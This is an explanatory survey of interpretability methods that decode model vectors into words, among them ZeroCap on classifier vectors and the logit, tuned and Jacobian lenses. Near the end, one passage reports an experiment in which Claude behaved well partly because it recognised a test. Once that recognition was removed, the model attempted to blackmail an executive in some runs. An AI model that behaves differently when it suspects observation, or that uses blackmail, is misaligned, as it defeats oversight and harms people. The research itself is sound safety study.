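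Subtracting Australia from Canberra should give the relation between a country and its capital, but when Tewel and colleagues added the result to other countries, they got "Berkeley" for the United Kingdom, "Chinese university" for China and "German university" for Germany. They suspect that the direction had picked up universities because Canberra is known for one. The language model's own biases would be unlikely to produce universities for three different countries, so the direction itself probably encodes something about them, and ZeroCap's output was more or less correct. The mistake was assuming that the subtraction isolated the idea of a capital. The benchmark reuses the same direction for several items, so this counts as several wrong answers, but for someone trying to find out what a vector contains, it may be one of the method's better results.

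## Testing the conjecture on the class vectors of image classifiers

The main evidence for Moayeri and colleagues' conjecture is their experiment on the class vectors of three ImageNet classifiers, in which human judges found over 92% of the decoded words relevant.

### The experiment

The three classifiers are roughly equal in size but were trained differently. ResNet-50, a convolutional network, and Swin-S, a transformer, both learned from ImageNet's labels. DINO ViT-S/8 is a transformer that learned its features without labels, so its class vectors must come from a classification layer fitted afterwards. For each class vector, ZeroCap added one token from GPT-2's vocabulary after "Image of a", so some outputs are word fragments such as "crocod". Decoding all 1,000 vectors of one model took minutes.

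The judges worked through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Moayeri and colleagues report that in each task, a worker saw a collage of images from one class and judged whether the decoded word described the main object. Workers chose from four answers: yes; somewhat, because it describes a similar object; no, but it describes another object common in the images; or no, it is unrelated. Two workers judged every combination of model and class, for a total of 6,000 judgements. They earned 5 cents a task, or about $15 an hour, so a typical judgement took about 12 seconds.

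The published percentages count the first three answers as successes. Subtracting them from one another gives the share of each answer:

| Answer | Swin-S | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the main object | 69.51% | 71.36% | 60.47% | 67.11% |
| Describes a similar object | 15.09% | 17.01% | 15.98% | 16.03% |
| Describes another common object | 9.88% | 6.77% | 15.73% | 10.79% |
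| Unrelated | 5.52% | 4.86% | 7.82% | 6.07% |
| Relevant (first three together) | 94.48% | 95.14% | 92.18% | 93.93% |

The better figure for how often captions describe the class is 67%, or 83% if near misses count. The paper's introduction uses the 92% for this.

Moayeri and colleagues also list the words for 45 randomly selected classes. A few of them show the range:

| Class | Swin-S | ResNet-50 | DINO ViT-S/8 |
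|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | monastery | monastery | monastery |
| Boa constrictor | python | python | python |
| Rapeseed | field | yellow | farm |
| Golf ball | a | golf | golf |
| T-shirt | member | shirt | comet |
| Ballpoint pen | 3 | glucose | neuron |

### How reliable the judgements are

The scale favours high scores because three of the four answers count as relevant, so a worker who clicked at random would produce a relevance score of 75%. The workers clearly did better than random, since they chose "describes the main object" more often than the 25% expected from random clicking.

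The agreement between workers is a bigger worry. Moayeri and colleagues call it generally high, because the two workers agreed on whether a word was related or unrelated in 88.94% of cases. They compare this with a chance level of 25%, which is a mistake. Two people who choose at random between two answers agree half the time. And when about 94% of all answers are "related", two people who answer independently at that rate will agree even more often:

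$$0.9393^2 + 0.0607^2 \approx 0.886$$

The workers agreed on relevance 88.9% of the time, about as often as two people would if each called 94% of words related without looking at the images. Agreement on the four-way scale was slightly further above chance, at 54% against roughly 49%.

The same numbers imply that both workers rarely rejected the same word. For Swin-S, about 110 of the 2,000 answers were "unrelated", and the two workers split on about 102 classes. That leaves eight "unrelated" answers, or four classes in 1,000 where both workers rejected the word. But Swin-S's words for the 45 listed classes include "a" for golf ball, "3" for ballpoint pen, "member" for T-shirt, "previously" for pot pie and "swarm" for poncho. If only four words in 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 45 would usually contain none, so the workers seem to have accepted many bad words. A strict reader would probably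 also reject "small" for front curtain, "building" for basenji (a dog), and "replica" for both Maltese and chiffonier, which brings the failures to about a fifth of the sample.

The decoding may still have worked. The published list allows a crude check, which is to give each class the word that ResNet-50's vector produced for the next class on the list. The alligator then gets "pocket", the lion "handgun" and red wine "bedroom". A few words still fit by luck, such as "Nokia" for radio and "box" for product packet, but nearly all the others are wrong. With the original pairings, most of the words are right or close. The class vectors must therefore contribute a good deal, and the list is better evidence of this than the percentages.

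### How much a relevant word tells the reader

Even a reliable relevance score would not measure how much information gets through. One way to measure it is in bits, where one bit halves the number of possibilities. Picking one class out of 1,000 takes $\log_2 1000 \approx 10$ bits. If a word is true of $k$ classes, and all classes are equally likely beforehand, the word supplies

$$\log_2 \frac{1000}{k} \text{ bits}$$

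ImageNet has about 118 dog breeds among its classes, so "dog" supplies about 3 bits and leaves about 7 missing.

| Word | Classes it is true of | Bits supplied | Bits missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| photo | 1,000 | 0 | 10 |
| animal | about 398 | 1.3 | 8.6 |
| dog | about 118 | 3.1 | 6.9 |
| snake | about 17 | 5.9 | 4.1 |
| lion | 1 | 10 | 0 |

A worker could call any of these words relevant to the right collage. Swin-S's vector for the Yorkshire terrier decoded to "photo", which is true of every class and so doesn't help identify this one. A decoder that could only tell animals from everything else, and produced "animal" for animals and "object" for the rest, would score close to 100% on relevance while conveying less than one of the ten bits needed to identify a class.

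The bit counts in the table are also upper limits, because they are correct only if the decoder would have produced a different word for a different kind of class. A decoder that always produced "dog" would be right about 118 classes but give no information about any of them.

A decoder might also have the opposite problem and reliably give "Saturn" for product packets and "comet" for T-shirts. Only a reader with the full code book, which lists the word for each class, could then recover the class from the word. A readout has to convey information through the ordinary meaning of the word, so a test has to involve a reader who doesn't have the code book.

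### Stricter tests

Moayeri and colleagues describe no control captions. Several controls would take little time or money, since the decoding takes minutes and the judging costs 5 cents a task.

The simplest control is to shuffle the words between classes. Workers would judge each collage with a word decoded from the same model's vector for another class, and these pairs would be mixed in with the real ones so that workers couldn't tell them apart. The words the decoder tends to produce and the workers' leniency would be the same for both, so the gap between the real and shuffled scores would measure what the vectors contribute. A relevance score of 94% would mean much more if the shuffled score were 10% than if it were 60%. A harder version would swap words only within a group of classes, such as dogs, to test whether the words convey anything more specific than the group.

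Random vectors would show what the pipeline produces when the input encodes no concept. ResNet-50's aligner discards most dimensions, so a vector with a random direction would lose about three quarters of its squared length on average. If the pipeline adds the aligner's offset, the offset would then have more influence on the result than it does for a real class vector. A fair control would therefore use random vectors with the same average and pattern of variation as the real class vectors.

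Running the decoder without a class vector would show which words it produces by default. GPT-2 can continue "Image of a" without CLIP to show the language model's own bias, and ZeroCap can decode CLIP's average image vector to show the bias of the whole pipeline. The published list suggests a bias towards astronomical words. The DINO model's vectors decoded to "Pluto" for the Maltese, "Saturn" for the product packet, "comet" for the T-shirt and "world" for the front curtain, and ResNet-50's vector for the front curtain also gave "Pluto". These class vectors are unlikely to all encode astronomy. More likely, the pipeline defaults to such words when the signal is weak, perhaps because web text often has "image of" before the name of a planet.

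A forced-choice test would directly measure how much information a decoded word carries about its class. A person would see only the word and pick the right class from ten collages. Accuracy depends heavily on the wrong answers. If the right class is a dog breed and the decoded word is "dog", a person who guesses among the dogs shown would be right about 61% of the time when the nine wrong answers are classes picked at random, but only 10% of the time, which is chance, when they are all other breeds. Reporting both accuracies would show how specific the words are.

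The forced choice also has a weakness, because a word scores badly if it names something the classifier relies on other than the object itself. "Freeway" would score badly for the water tower even if the network does use roads to recognize it. A high score would therefore be good evidence that the vector identifies the class, but a low score could mean either that the decoder failed or that the classifier uses surprising cues. Telling these apart requires a test on the classifier itself.

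### Why class vectors may be an easy case

Class vectors were supposed to be a hard test for ZeroCap because they don't come from photographs. But in some networks they end up very close to averages over photographs. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, studied classifiers that keep training after they already label nearly every training image correctly. They found that the last layer settles into a simple geometric pattern, which they named neural collapse. It has four parts:

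1. The activations of all training images in a class shrink towards the class average.
2. The class averages, measured from the overall average, become equally long and equally far apart in angle.
3. The class vectors line up with these centred class averages, up to a common rescaling.
4. The classifier ends up choosing the class whose average is nearest to the activation.

Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks of three types on seven datasets. They trained thirty of these on ImageNet, with 600 images per class and 300 passes over the data.

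The third part matters here. If $w_c$ is the class vector, $\mu_c$ the average activation for the class and $\mu$ the average over all images, then for some constant $\alpha$

$$w_c \approx \alpha(\mu_c - \mu)$$

Applying the aligner's matrix $W^{\top}$ gives

$$W^{\top} w_c \approx \alpha\left(W^{\top}\mu_c - W^{\top}\mu\right)$$

The aligner is meant to turn activations into CLIP's image vectors, and because it is linear, it maps the average activation to the average of the mapped vectors. For the lion class, the right-hand side is therefore roughly CLIP's average vector for photographs of lions minus its average vector for all photographs. ZeroCap can already handle some differences of this kind, so under neural collapse, decoding a class vector is not very different from ordinary captioning.

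Neural collapse also makes it reasonable for the pipeline to treat a class vector as a typical example of its class rather than as a detector for it. The same is not guaranteed for a direction that an algorithm finds elsewhere in a network.

It is unclear how far the three classifiers had collapsed. Papyan and colleagues used no data augmentation (randomly cropping and altering training images) and tracked networks past 99.6% training accuracy on ImageNet. Widely used ImageNet classifiers normally train with augmentation and stop well short of that accuracy. The fully symmetric pattern also requires at least as many dimensions as classes. ResNet-50 has enough dimensions (2,048), but Swin-S has too few (768).

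Partial collapse may be enough, though. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024) stresses that collapse is a matter of degree and begins before the training error reaches zero. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) proves that class averages and class vectors align under fairly weak conditions in networks that end in at least two linear layers. *Test Case Prioritization for DNNs via Neural Collapse Instability* (2026) relies on this alignment to use a classifier's weights as a stand-in for the geometry of its class averages. However, *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) shows a network that collapses on its training images but not on test images, which is less of a problem for decoding because both the class averages and the aligner come from training images.

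The DINO model is the exception. It learned its features without labels, so nothing pushed images of the same class together, and it has the lowest scores in the study. This fits the idea that decoding works best when class vectors resemble average images, but it is weak evidence because DINO is a single model that differs from the others in several ways. A direct check would decode each class vector and the corresponding centred class average, then count how often the words match. If they nearly always match, the experiment mostly shows that ZeroCap can caption an average image.

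Class vectors have other advantages. Every ImageNet class has a name, and most of the names are nouns for visible objects, which fit naturally after "Image of a". CLIP learned from web captions, which mention many of these objects. Moayeri and colleagues fitted the aligner on photographs of the same 1,000 classes, so it is likely to preserve the differences between those classes.

### What class vectors leave untested

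Among the concepts that have had little testing, textures are the closest to image classes. Moayeri and colleagues tested them only from words to images, using a short list that included the right answer. A decoder instead has to find "polka-dotted" among the tokens that GPT-2 predicts after "Image of a", and many texture words are rare or take several tokens.

Relations are even harder to read out, because "on top of" can't follow "Image of a" and one token can't distinguish "a bird in a tree" from "a tree with no bird". ZeroCap's analogy benchmark never decoded a relation on its own. Moayeri and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so a direction that stands for the absence of something is likely to be read out as the thing itself.

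A readout would be most useful for finding spurious cues, but this experiment offers only suggestive evidence that it can do so. In about 11% of judgements, workers thought the word described some other object common in the images, but the classifier may not use that object. Another experiment by Moayeri and colleagues gives more direct evidence. They trained a small classifier whose only inputs were an image's similarities to 28 named attributes, so they could calculate how much each attribute added to a class score. When this classifier labelled a truck as a ship, the attribute "blue" favoured "ship" over "truck" more than any other did, presumably because of the sky. This method identifies the cue by calculation instead of workers' judgements, but it explains a new classifier built from those attributes and can only find cues that are on the list.

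The test's design excludes concepts without a name, because every class vector has one. For an unnamed direction, there is no collage of the right class to show to workers. The usual substitute is a set of images that activate the direction most strongly. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this approach for features of CLIP and of DINOv2, a later self-supervised vision model. People look at the top images for a feature and work out what they share, which is how they found a feature that responds to dental imagery. This process doesn't involve a text decoder, so the resulting labels could be used to check one independently.

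### Naming directions through CLIP since 2025

Later work names features that nobody labelled in advance, usually by choosing text from a list instead of generating it. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) trains CLIP itself to produce sparse features that respond to both images and text, so it needs no aligner. It names a feature by the vocabulary words that activate it most. The top words and top images match well in the examples it shows, including features for dogs and cats. One feature responds to images of British currency, buildings and food, while its top words are mostly names of cities. "British" is a good label for this feature, but a person has to infer it, and an automatic method that took the top word would have named a city. The paper gives only examples, so it doesn't show how often the naming fails.

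*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* comes closer to the original problem because it applies the same kind of aligner to ordinary classifiers. Its method, TEXTER, splits an image's activation into sparse autoencoder features and finds the six that contribute most to the prediction. It then synthesises a new image that activates those six features strongly and sends that image's activation through the aligner. This avoids one weakness of the 2023 pipeline because the aligner receives an activation from an image, though an artificial one, rather than a bare direction. However, TEXTER names the six features together, not separately.

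To check that the synthetic images preserved the relevant information, the researchers ran the classifier on them. A vision transformer assigned the original label to 99% of the images generated from sparse autoencoder features, but to only 11% of those generated from its ordinary neurons. For ResNet-50, ordinary neurons did better than sparse features, at 92% against 83%. Sparse features therefore seem essential for transformers but not for convolutional networks.

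The naming is less convincing. TEXTER picks from 130 phrases per class, 100 from a language model given the class name and 30 from a vision-language model given both the class name and the image, so almost any choice will sound plausible. On ResNet-50, phrases picked at random as a control had a CLIP similarity of 0.205 to the synthetic images, phrases chosen by matching the whole original image had 0.207, and TEXTER's had 0.227. TEXTER's advantage is small, and the comparison uses the same synthetic images that TEXTER used to choose its phrases.

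The same researchers, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026), then tested whether moving an activation towards a text raises the classifier's score for the predicted class, in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*. For each candidate text, they find the direction in the classifier's space that most increases the cosine between the mapped activation and the text's CLIP vector, and measure how fast the class score changes along it. Their method, FaithTrace, chooses the texts whose directions raise the score fastest.

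When the classifier's last layer is linear, the gradient of a class score is simply the class vector. With the aligner written as $h(z) = W^{\top}z + b$, their formula becomes

$$\text{score}(t) = \frac{(W^{\top}w_c)\cdot(\hat t - s\,\hat h)}{\lVert W(\hat t - s\,\hat h)\rVert}$$

Here $\hat t$ is the text's CLIP vector and $\hat h$ the mapped activation, both scaled to length 1, and $s$ is their cosine. The bracket in the numerator is the part of the text's vector perpendicular to the mapped activation. So FaithTrace compares texts with $W^{\top}w_c$, which, apart from scale and any offset, is the class vector that the 2023 pipeline gives to ZeroCap. This is a good argument for using $W^{\top}w_c$ without the offset, because it indicates which texts point in a direction that raises the class score.

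Yamauchi and colleagues tested the methods on 1,000 images from 200 ImageNet classes. The table gives the share of first-choice texts that point the wrong way, meaning that moving towards them lowers the score of the predicted class.

| How the text was chosen | ResNet-50 | ViT | DINO ViT-S/8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random from the list | 85.5% | 62.1% | 78.7% |
| Closest to the whole image in CLIP's space | 39.0% | 42.1% | 48.7% |
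| TEXTER | 25.4% | 27.4% | 62.5% |
| FaithTrace | 3.6% | 0.7% | 4.2% |

FaithTrace's low rates are expected, because it chooses texts by the quantity that the table measures. In the more informative second row, a text that CLIP rates as a good match for the image points against the classifier's decision in 39% to 49% of cases. People would probably call most of these texts relevant, so relevance to the image is a poor guide to what drives the score. Still, the random control shows that matching the image is far better than picking from the list at random.

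That advantage largely disappears over larger steps. Yamauchi and colleagues also moved the activations by up to 32% of their length towards the three best texts and added up the changes in the classifier's confidence. For ResNet-50, the total was 0.0002 for texts that matched the image and 0.0018 for random ones. For DINO ViT-S/8, both totals were negative, and the total for matching texts was slightly lower. All these figures depend on the aligner and on CLIP, so they can't reflect any cue that the aligner discards.

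The random-text baseline in both papers improves on the 2023 study, but it controls only for the choice among phrases. Neither paper reports decoding random or shuffled vectors, or a forced-choice test of whether the class can be identified from the text. Those controls matter even more here because the list of phrases already depends on the class name.

Their best example involves a spurious cue. A classifier labelled a photograph of a jay as a little blue heron. Matching the whole image gave "bird in motion", while FaithTrace gave "wetland habitat", and most of the training photographs of little blue herons do show wetlands. Discoveries like this would make a readout worth having. Putting the same jay in front of a different background and checking whether the heron score falls would show whether the wetland explanation is correct.

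## Projecting a vector onto a language model's vocabulary

Putting an image classifier's vector into words requires an aligner and a separate text generator. A researcher can decode a vector from inside a language model into text by applying the model's own last step, the unembedding matrix. This needs no second network or search, and, unlike in ZeroCap, every token in the vocabulary is a candidate. However, training fits the unembedding matrix to vectors from the last layer, and most of the interesting vectors come from earlier layers.

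### The logit lens

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, introduced this shortcut as the "logit lens". (Logits are the scores a model gives to tokens before it turns them into probabilities.) The method takes the vector $h$ from a middle layer, normalises it as the model does before its last step, multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, and lists the tokens with the highest probabilities:

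$$\text{LogitLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(h))$$

The normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's numbers and rescales the result to a standard size. The softmax, given earlier, turns scores into probabilities. The final vector is $h$ plus everything the later layers add to it, so the logit lens amounts to assuming that they add nothing.

nostalgebraist tried this on GPT-2, whose largest version has 48 layers, a residual stream of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. The earliest layers often gave nonsense. Somewhat later layers gave words of roughly the right kind, and these became better guesses further up. In one passage, the text so far ended in "an aut", and a middle layer's top continuation was "oreceptor", which later layers replaced with the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the guess went from "million" to a comma, although the actual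 next word was "billion".

A vector from a middle layer should look like an unfinished version of the final one, for two reasons. First, each layer adds its output to the same running vector, so the coordinates stay the same from layer to layer unless training favours changing them. Second, training usually penalises the squares of the weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. A single change of size 2 has a penalty of 4, while two changes of size 1 have a total penalty of 2. This doesn't guarantee that the lens will work. As nostalgebraist points out, a network could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute exactly what GPT-2 computes, and the lens would then return gibberish.

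Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, used the lens to follow GPT-2 Medium as it answered a question about the capital of Poland. After layer 18 the top token was "Poland". In layer 19 the MLP added its output to the stream, and the top token became "Warsaw". To test whether this output caused the change, they replaced the MLP outputs of several late layers with vectors of this kind while the model read a meaningless repeating list that included "China". "Beijing" then became the top token. Across all the countries, the correct capital rose from about tenth place to third on average, and came first in 21% of cases.

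This is good evidence that the words from the lens can correspond to steps in the computation. But the layer-19 vector stands for an operation, roughly "replace the country with its capital", and projecting it by itself might give a list of cities. A reader would then have to guess that it represents a relation. Leaving aside normalisation and later layers, adding the vector changes a given token's score by the same amount in every context, so it probably raises the scores of capitals in general, while the rest of the stream makes Beijing score higher than Warsaw.

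### A worked example

A two-dimensional example with three tokens shows how the lens works and how it can mislead. It leaves out the normalisation. The output vectors are $(1, 0)$ for "Paris", $(0.8, 0.6)$ for "France" and $(0, 1)$ for "the". For $h = (2, 1)$ the scores are

- Paris: $2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 = 2$
- France: $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$
- the: $2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 = 1$

Now suppose that every activation at this layer also contains the offset $(0, 3)$, whatever the input, and that later layers always remove it. The offset makes no difference to the model's final output, but the lens skips the layers that remove it and so gives different probabilities:

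| Vector | Paris | France | the |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(2, 1)$ | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.14 |
| $(2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4)$ | 0.06 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

"The" now ties with "France", and "Paris" has almost disappeared, though nothing specific to the input has changed. This is a form of the decoder's prior, which here comes from what all activations at a layer share.

A concept vector built as a difference of averages doesn't have this problem, because the offset cancels, as it did with the aligner. In this respect, the logit lens is safer for such vectors than for the activations it was designed to read. But its probabilities are less meaningful, because the length of a concept vector is often arbitrary. Multiplying $(2, 1)$ by ten raises the probability of "France" from 0.47 to 0.88 without changing the order of the tokens. The normalisation in a real model removes this dependence by giving every vector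 a standard size, but then the probabilities partly reflect that size. The ranking of the tokens is therefore more useful than their probabilities for interpreting a concept vector.

Researchers have used this projection for some time, both to label sparse autoencoder features by the tokens the features promote and to sanity-check steering vectors, which they add to activations to change a model's behaviour.

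### Where the logit lens fails

The early layers are the least readable. nostalgebraist found that their top tokens were sometimes simple guesses about the next word but just as often "weird nonsense like 'Garland'". The method also works much better on some models than on others. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) report that it gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar to GPT-2. For two other open models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. If the top token at such a layer is "lion", a reader can't tell whether the vector encodes that the text is about lions or only that the input token is "lion".

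They give two reasons why the coordinates can differ between layers. First, a few of the vector's dimensions may vary far more than the rest, and these outliers aren't spread evenly over the layers. In Pythia 12B, another open model, two of them appear at layer 4 and dominate the statistics from there on. Second, even without the outliers, the pattern of variation drifts with depth and often changes sharply at the last layer, the only one the unembedding matrix is trained on.

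The lens is also limited to single tokens. A concept such as "prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, has no token of its own, so at best its parts appear separately in the list.

Even when the lens works well, it may miss concepts the model has recognised, because the unembedding matrix scores candidates for the next token. In another of nostalgebraist's examples, GPT-2 read a passage that used the word "plasma" and then set up an exact repetition. GPT-2 correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the last layers. The model must have kept the information somewhere to copy it, so a word's absence from the list is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. nostalgebraist described the method as showing "some of what is going on, not all of it".

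### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues tried to repair the method by fitting a small correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h + b_\ell)$$

The vector $b_\ell$ supplies what the later layers add on average. In the worked example it would be $(0, -3)$, which removes the offset and restores the original probabilities. The matrix $A_\ell$ translates from the coordinates of layer $\ell$ to those of the last layer, like the aligner between a classifier and CLIP, but within a single network.

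Fitting the correction means running text through the model and adjusting $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ until the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible. This takes 250 steps of about 260,000 tokens each, and the model's weights stay fixed. For a stream of 1,600 numbers, each layer needs about 2.6 million fitted values. The fit uses no descriptions of vectors, so the tuned lens still counts as an untrained readout, even though it has a large fitted map.

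They measured how far each lens favours certain words regardless of the input. For every token $v$ in the vocabulary, they averaged the model's final probability over a large sample of text to get $p(v)$, and averaged the lens's probability over the same text to get $q(v)$. The bias is the divergence between the two:

$$D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log_2 \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

If every input produced the same vector as in the worked example, the offset would cause a bias of about 0.8 bits. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens had a bias of 4 to 5 bits at most layers. Each bit is a factor of two, so the lens underestimated the probability of the tokens the model tends to predict by a factor of about 16 to 32, as a geometric average. By the same measure, the final predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models compared (160 million and 12 billion parameters) differed by only 0.0068 bits.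 The tuned lens had a much lower bias and predicted the next token better at every depth.

A map with millions of fitted values might find patterns that the model itself doesn't use. To check, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most influence the tuned lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. These directions also tended to have an unusually large influence on the model's own output. The maps fitted to LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a chat model derived from it, with little or no loss.

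For concept vectors, though, the tuned lens can give misleading words, because it is trained to match the model's final prediction and not to name intermediate concepts. Suppose a model completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. A middle layer may represent "spider", but the final prediction is "8", so mapping the spider direction straight to "8" lowers the training error. Someone who decodes the vector would then get a consequence of the concept instead of its name. Later work at the AI company Anthropic, described below, found that the tuned lens tends to skip ahead to the output in this way, and rated it less useful than the plain logit lens for studying intermediate steps.

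Anyone decoding a difference of activations should also leave out $b_\ell$, as with the aligner's offset.

### Vectors that project onto unrelated text

All of these methods assume that a vector's nearest words are related to what the vector does. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021) showed in *Prompt Waywardness* that this assumption can fail badly. They studied continuous prompts, which are sequences of vectors that a researcher places in front of a language model's input and adjusts until the model performs a task, without changing the model's weights. People often interpret such a prompt by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding has the highest dot product with it, which should give a readable instruction.

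Khashabi and colleagues trained prompts to perform a task while reading as something else. They minimised

$$\text{task error} + \gamma \times \text{squared distance to the embeddings of a chosen text}$$

with $\gamma = 0.01$, on a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. The 62 chosen texts were 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from a large collection of documents. For each text they also trained an unconstrained prompt of the same length, to see how much accuracy the disguise cost.

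| Task | Accuracy, unconstrained | Accuracy, disguised | Relative loss | Overlap with the chosen text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 2 grades | 92.4% | 91.9% | 0.6% | 98.1% |
| Film reviews, 5 grades | 50.3% | 49.3% | 2.0% | 94.2% |
| News topics | 88.1% | 87.3% | 0.8% | 97.4% |
| Subjective or objective | 90.5% | 89.2% | 1.5% | 95.9% |
| Type of answer a question needs | 88.0% | 86.0% | 2.3% | 86.1% |

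An overlap of 94% usually means that one word is different. One prompt that sorted news articles by topic projected onto an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts, and a prompt for grading film reviews projected onto a line of computer code. Prompts that projected onto a true description of their task did no better than those that projected onto unrelated text, with an average loss of about 1.6% compared with 1.5%.

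The explanation has two parts. First, many vectors share the same nearest token. In the worked example, "France" comes first for every vector $(x, y)$ with $y$ between $x/3$ and $2x$. These vectors form a 45-degree wedge that includes both $(2, 1)$ and $(2, 3)$. Second, a deep network can respond very differently to vectors within the same wedge. This also fits the finding that the disguise caused a smaller loss in larger models. On the simpler film-review task, the loss was 1.2% for the smallest GPT-2 and 0.2% for the largest.

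These prompts were designed to mislead, and the search for each one started from the embeddings of the chosen text. The experiment therefore shows that misleading vectors exist close to ordinary words, but not that they are common. Nothing in normal training pushes vectors to look like computer code. But Khashabi and colleagues note that ordinary continuous prompts also project onto seemingly irrelevant tokens. Prompts also enter before the first layer, so the whole network can still act on small differences. A vector near the end has fewer layers ahead of it, so its nearest words should be a better guide to its effect.

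Mistakes in the disguised prompts can hint at the real task. In one prompt for grading film reviews, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and accuracy rose from 51.2% to 53.6%. In a prompt for sorting news, the name "Messi" replaced a word of the instruction. Both new words have an obvious connection to the task, so a reader who knew to look for out-of-place words might have learned something from them, even though the literal meaning of the prompt was misleading.

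### Finding what a model is ready to say

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) replace the question behind the logit lens with a causal one, asking which tokens become more likely, on average, when a given vector is present in the middle of the network. They work at Anthropic and ran their experiments on its Claude models.

Their tool is the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. A Jacobian is a table of sensitivities. Here it records how much each number in the final vector changes when someone slightly changes each number in the middle vector. Gurnee and colleagues compute it on 1,000 prompts and take the average:

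$$J_\ell = \text{average of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}$$

Here $t$ is the position of the token whose vector changes, and $t'$ is the same position or any later one. The readout is then

$$\text{JLens}(h) = \text{softmax}(W_U \cdot \text{norm}(J_\ell h))$$

The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix. Suppose that in the worked example the later layers rotate the direction $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$. The logit lens decodes the middle vector $(0, 1)$ directly as "the", while the J-lens applies the rotation first and decodes the result as "Paris". In a real model, the two methods mostly agree in the last few layers and diverge in earlier layers.

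Averaging the Jacobian over many prompts reduces noise and also helps isolate the model's general tendency to mention a concept. On a single prompt, the Jacobian mixes this tendency with how the model uses the concept in that prompt. For example, a spider vector may make "8" more likely in a question about legs, but over many different prompts the remaining effect should be to make "spider" more likely. Including later positions matters for the same reason, because the lens then also picks up words the model might say further on. The tuned lens, by contrast, learns from correlations with the next prediction.

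The J-lens needs no fitting, but it relies on a linear approximation. It also has no counterpart to $b_\ell$, so an offset that all activations share can still distort its scores unless $J_\ell$ shrinks that offset. This is a reason to apply the J-lens to differences and other directions, which have no shared offset.

*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* is one study that does so. This 2026 paper ranks the tokens by their dot product with the direction and reports both the highest and the lowest. It also approximates the direction as a sum of a few J-lens vectors, one J-lens vector per token, with no negative amounts. Such sums aren't unique. In the worked example,

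$$(2, 1) = 2\,\text{Paris} + 1\,\text{the} \approx 0.67\,\text{Paris} + 1.67\,\text{France}$$

Both are correct, but only the second mentions France. A procedure that starts with the best-matching token will find the second, so the words the reader sees depend partly on the procedure.

### What the interventions showed

The main advance over earlier lenses is that Gurnee and colleagues test more thoroughly whether the decoded words affect the model's behavior. In their basic experiment, they measure how much of two J-lens vectors an activation contains, then swap the two amounts and leave the rest of the activation unchanged. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8". "Spider" appears in the J-lens at middle layers, although it is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they swap the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors,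 the answer changes to "6".

The spider vector may partly encode the answer, "8". A test of this possibility compared exchanging the intermediate concepts with exchanging the answers. Exchanging the intermediate concepts took effect at earlier layers, by about 17% of the network's depth. On 50 two-step questions, this exchange produced the expected new answer in 70% of cases for Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. It succeeded less often, in 76 of 192 cases, in a test across sixteen kinds of question, such as asking for a country's capital, language or continent. It worked best for countries and poorly for number words. In most of the failures, the original concept had been weak in the J-lens before the exchange.

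Unlike a human judgement of relevance, the exchange shows that the model uses a direction corresponding to "spider" to reach its answer.

But a correct word doesn't show which of the model's tasks depend on it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 two tasks involving passages in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the readout for both. When they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-lens and asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model switched from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo. When they made the same swap and asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

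In another test, the model continued a text while keeping its lines to about the same length, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers instead asked how long the lines were, numbers appeared, and swapping them changed the answer. The model clearly had the information in both cases, but the lens detected it only when the task required the model to report the number or reason with it.

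The paper calls the vectors that the lens can read a "global workspace", after a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once. It takes no position on whether language models have experiences, and the evidence for the readout doesn't depend on the comparison with the brain.

The approach is also useful in safety testing. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an executive, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens as Sonnet 4.5 read the prompt. Removing the corresponding directions reduced how often the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. The model's apparent recognition of the test had therefore contributed to its good behaviour, though it still did not attempt blackmail in most runs after the directions were removed.

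### How much the words leave out

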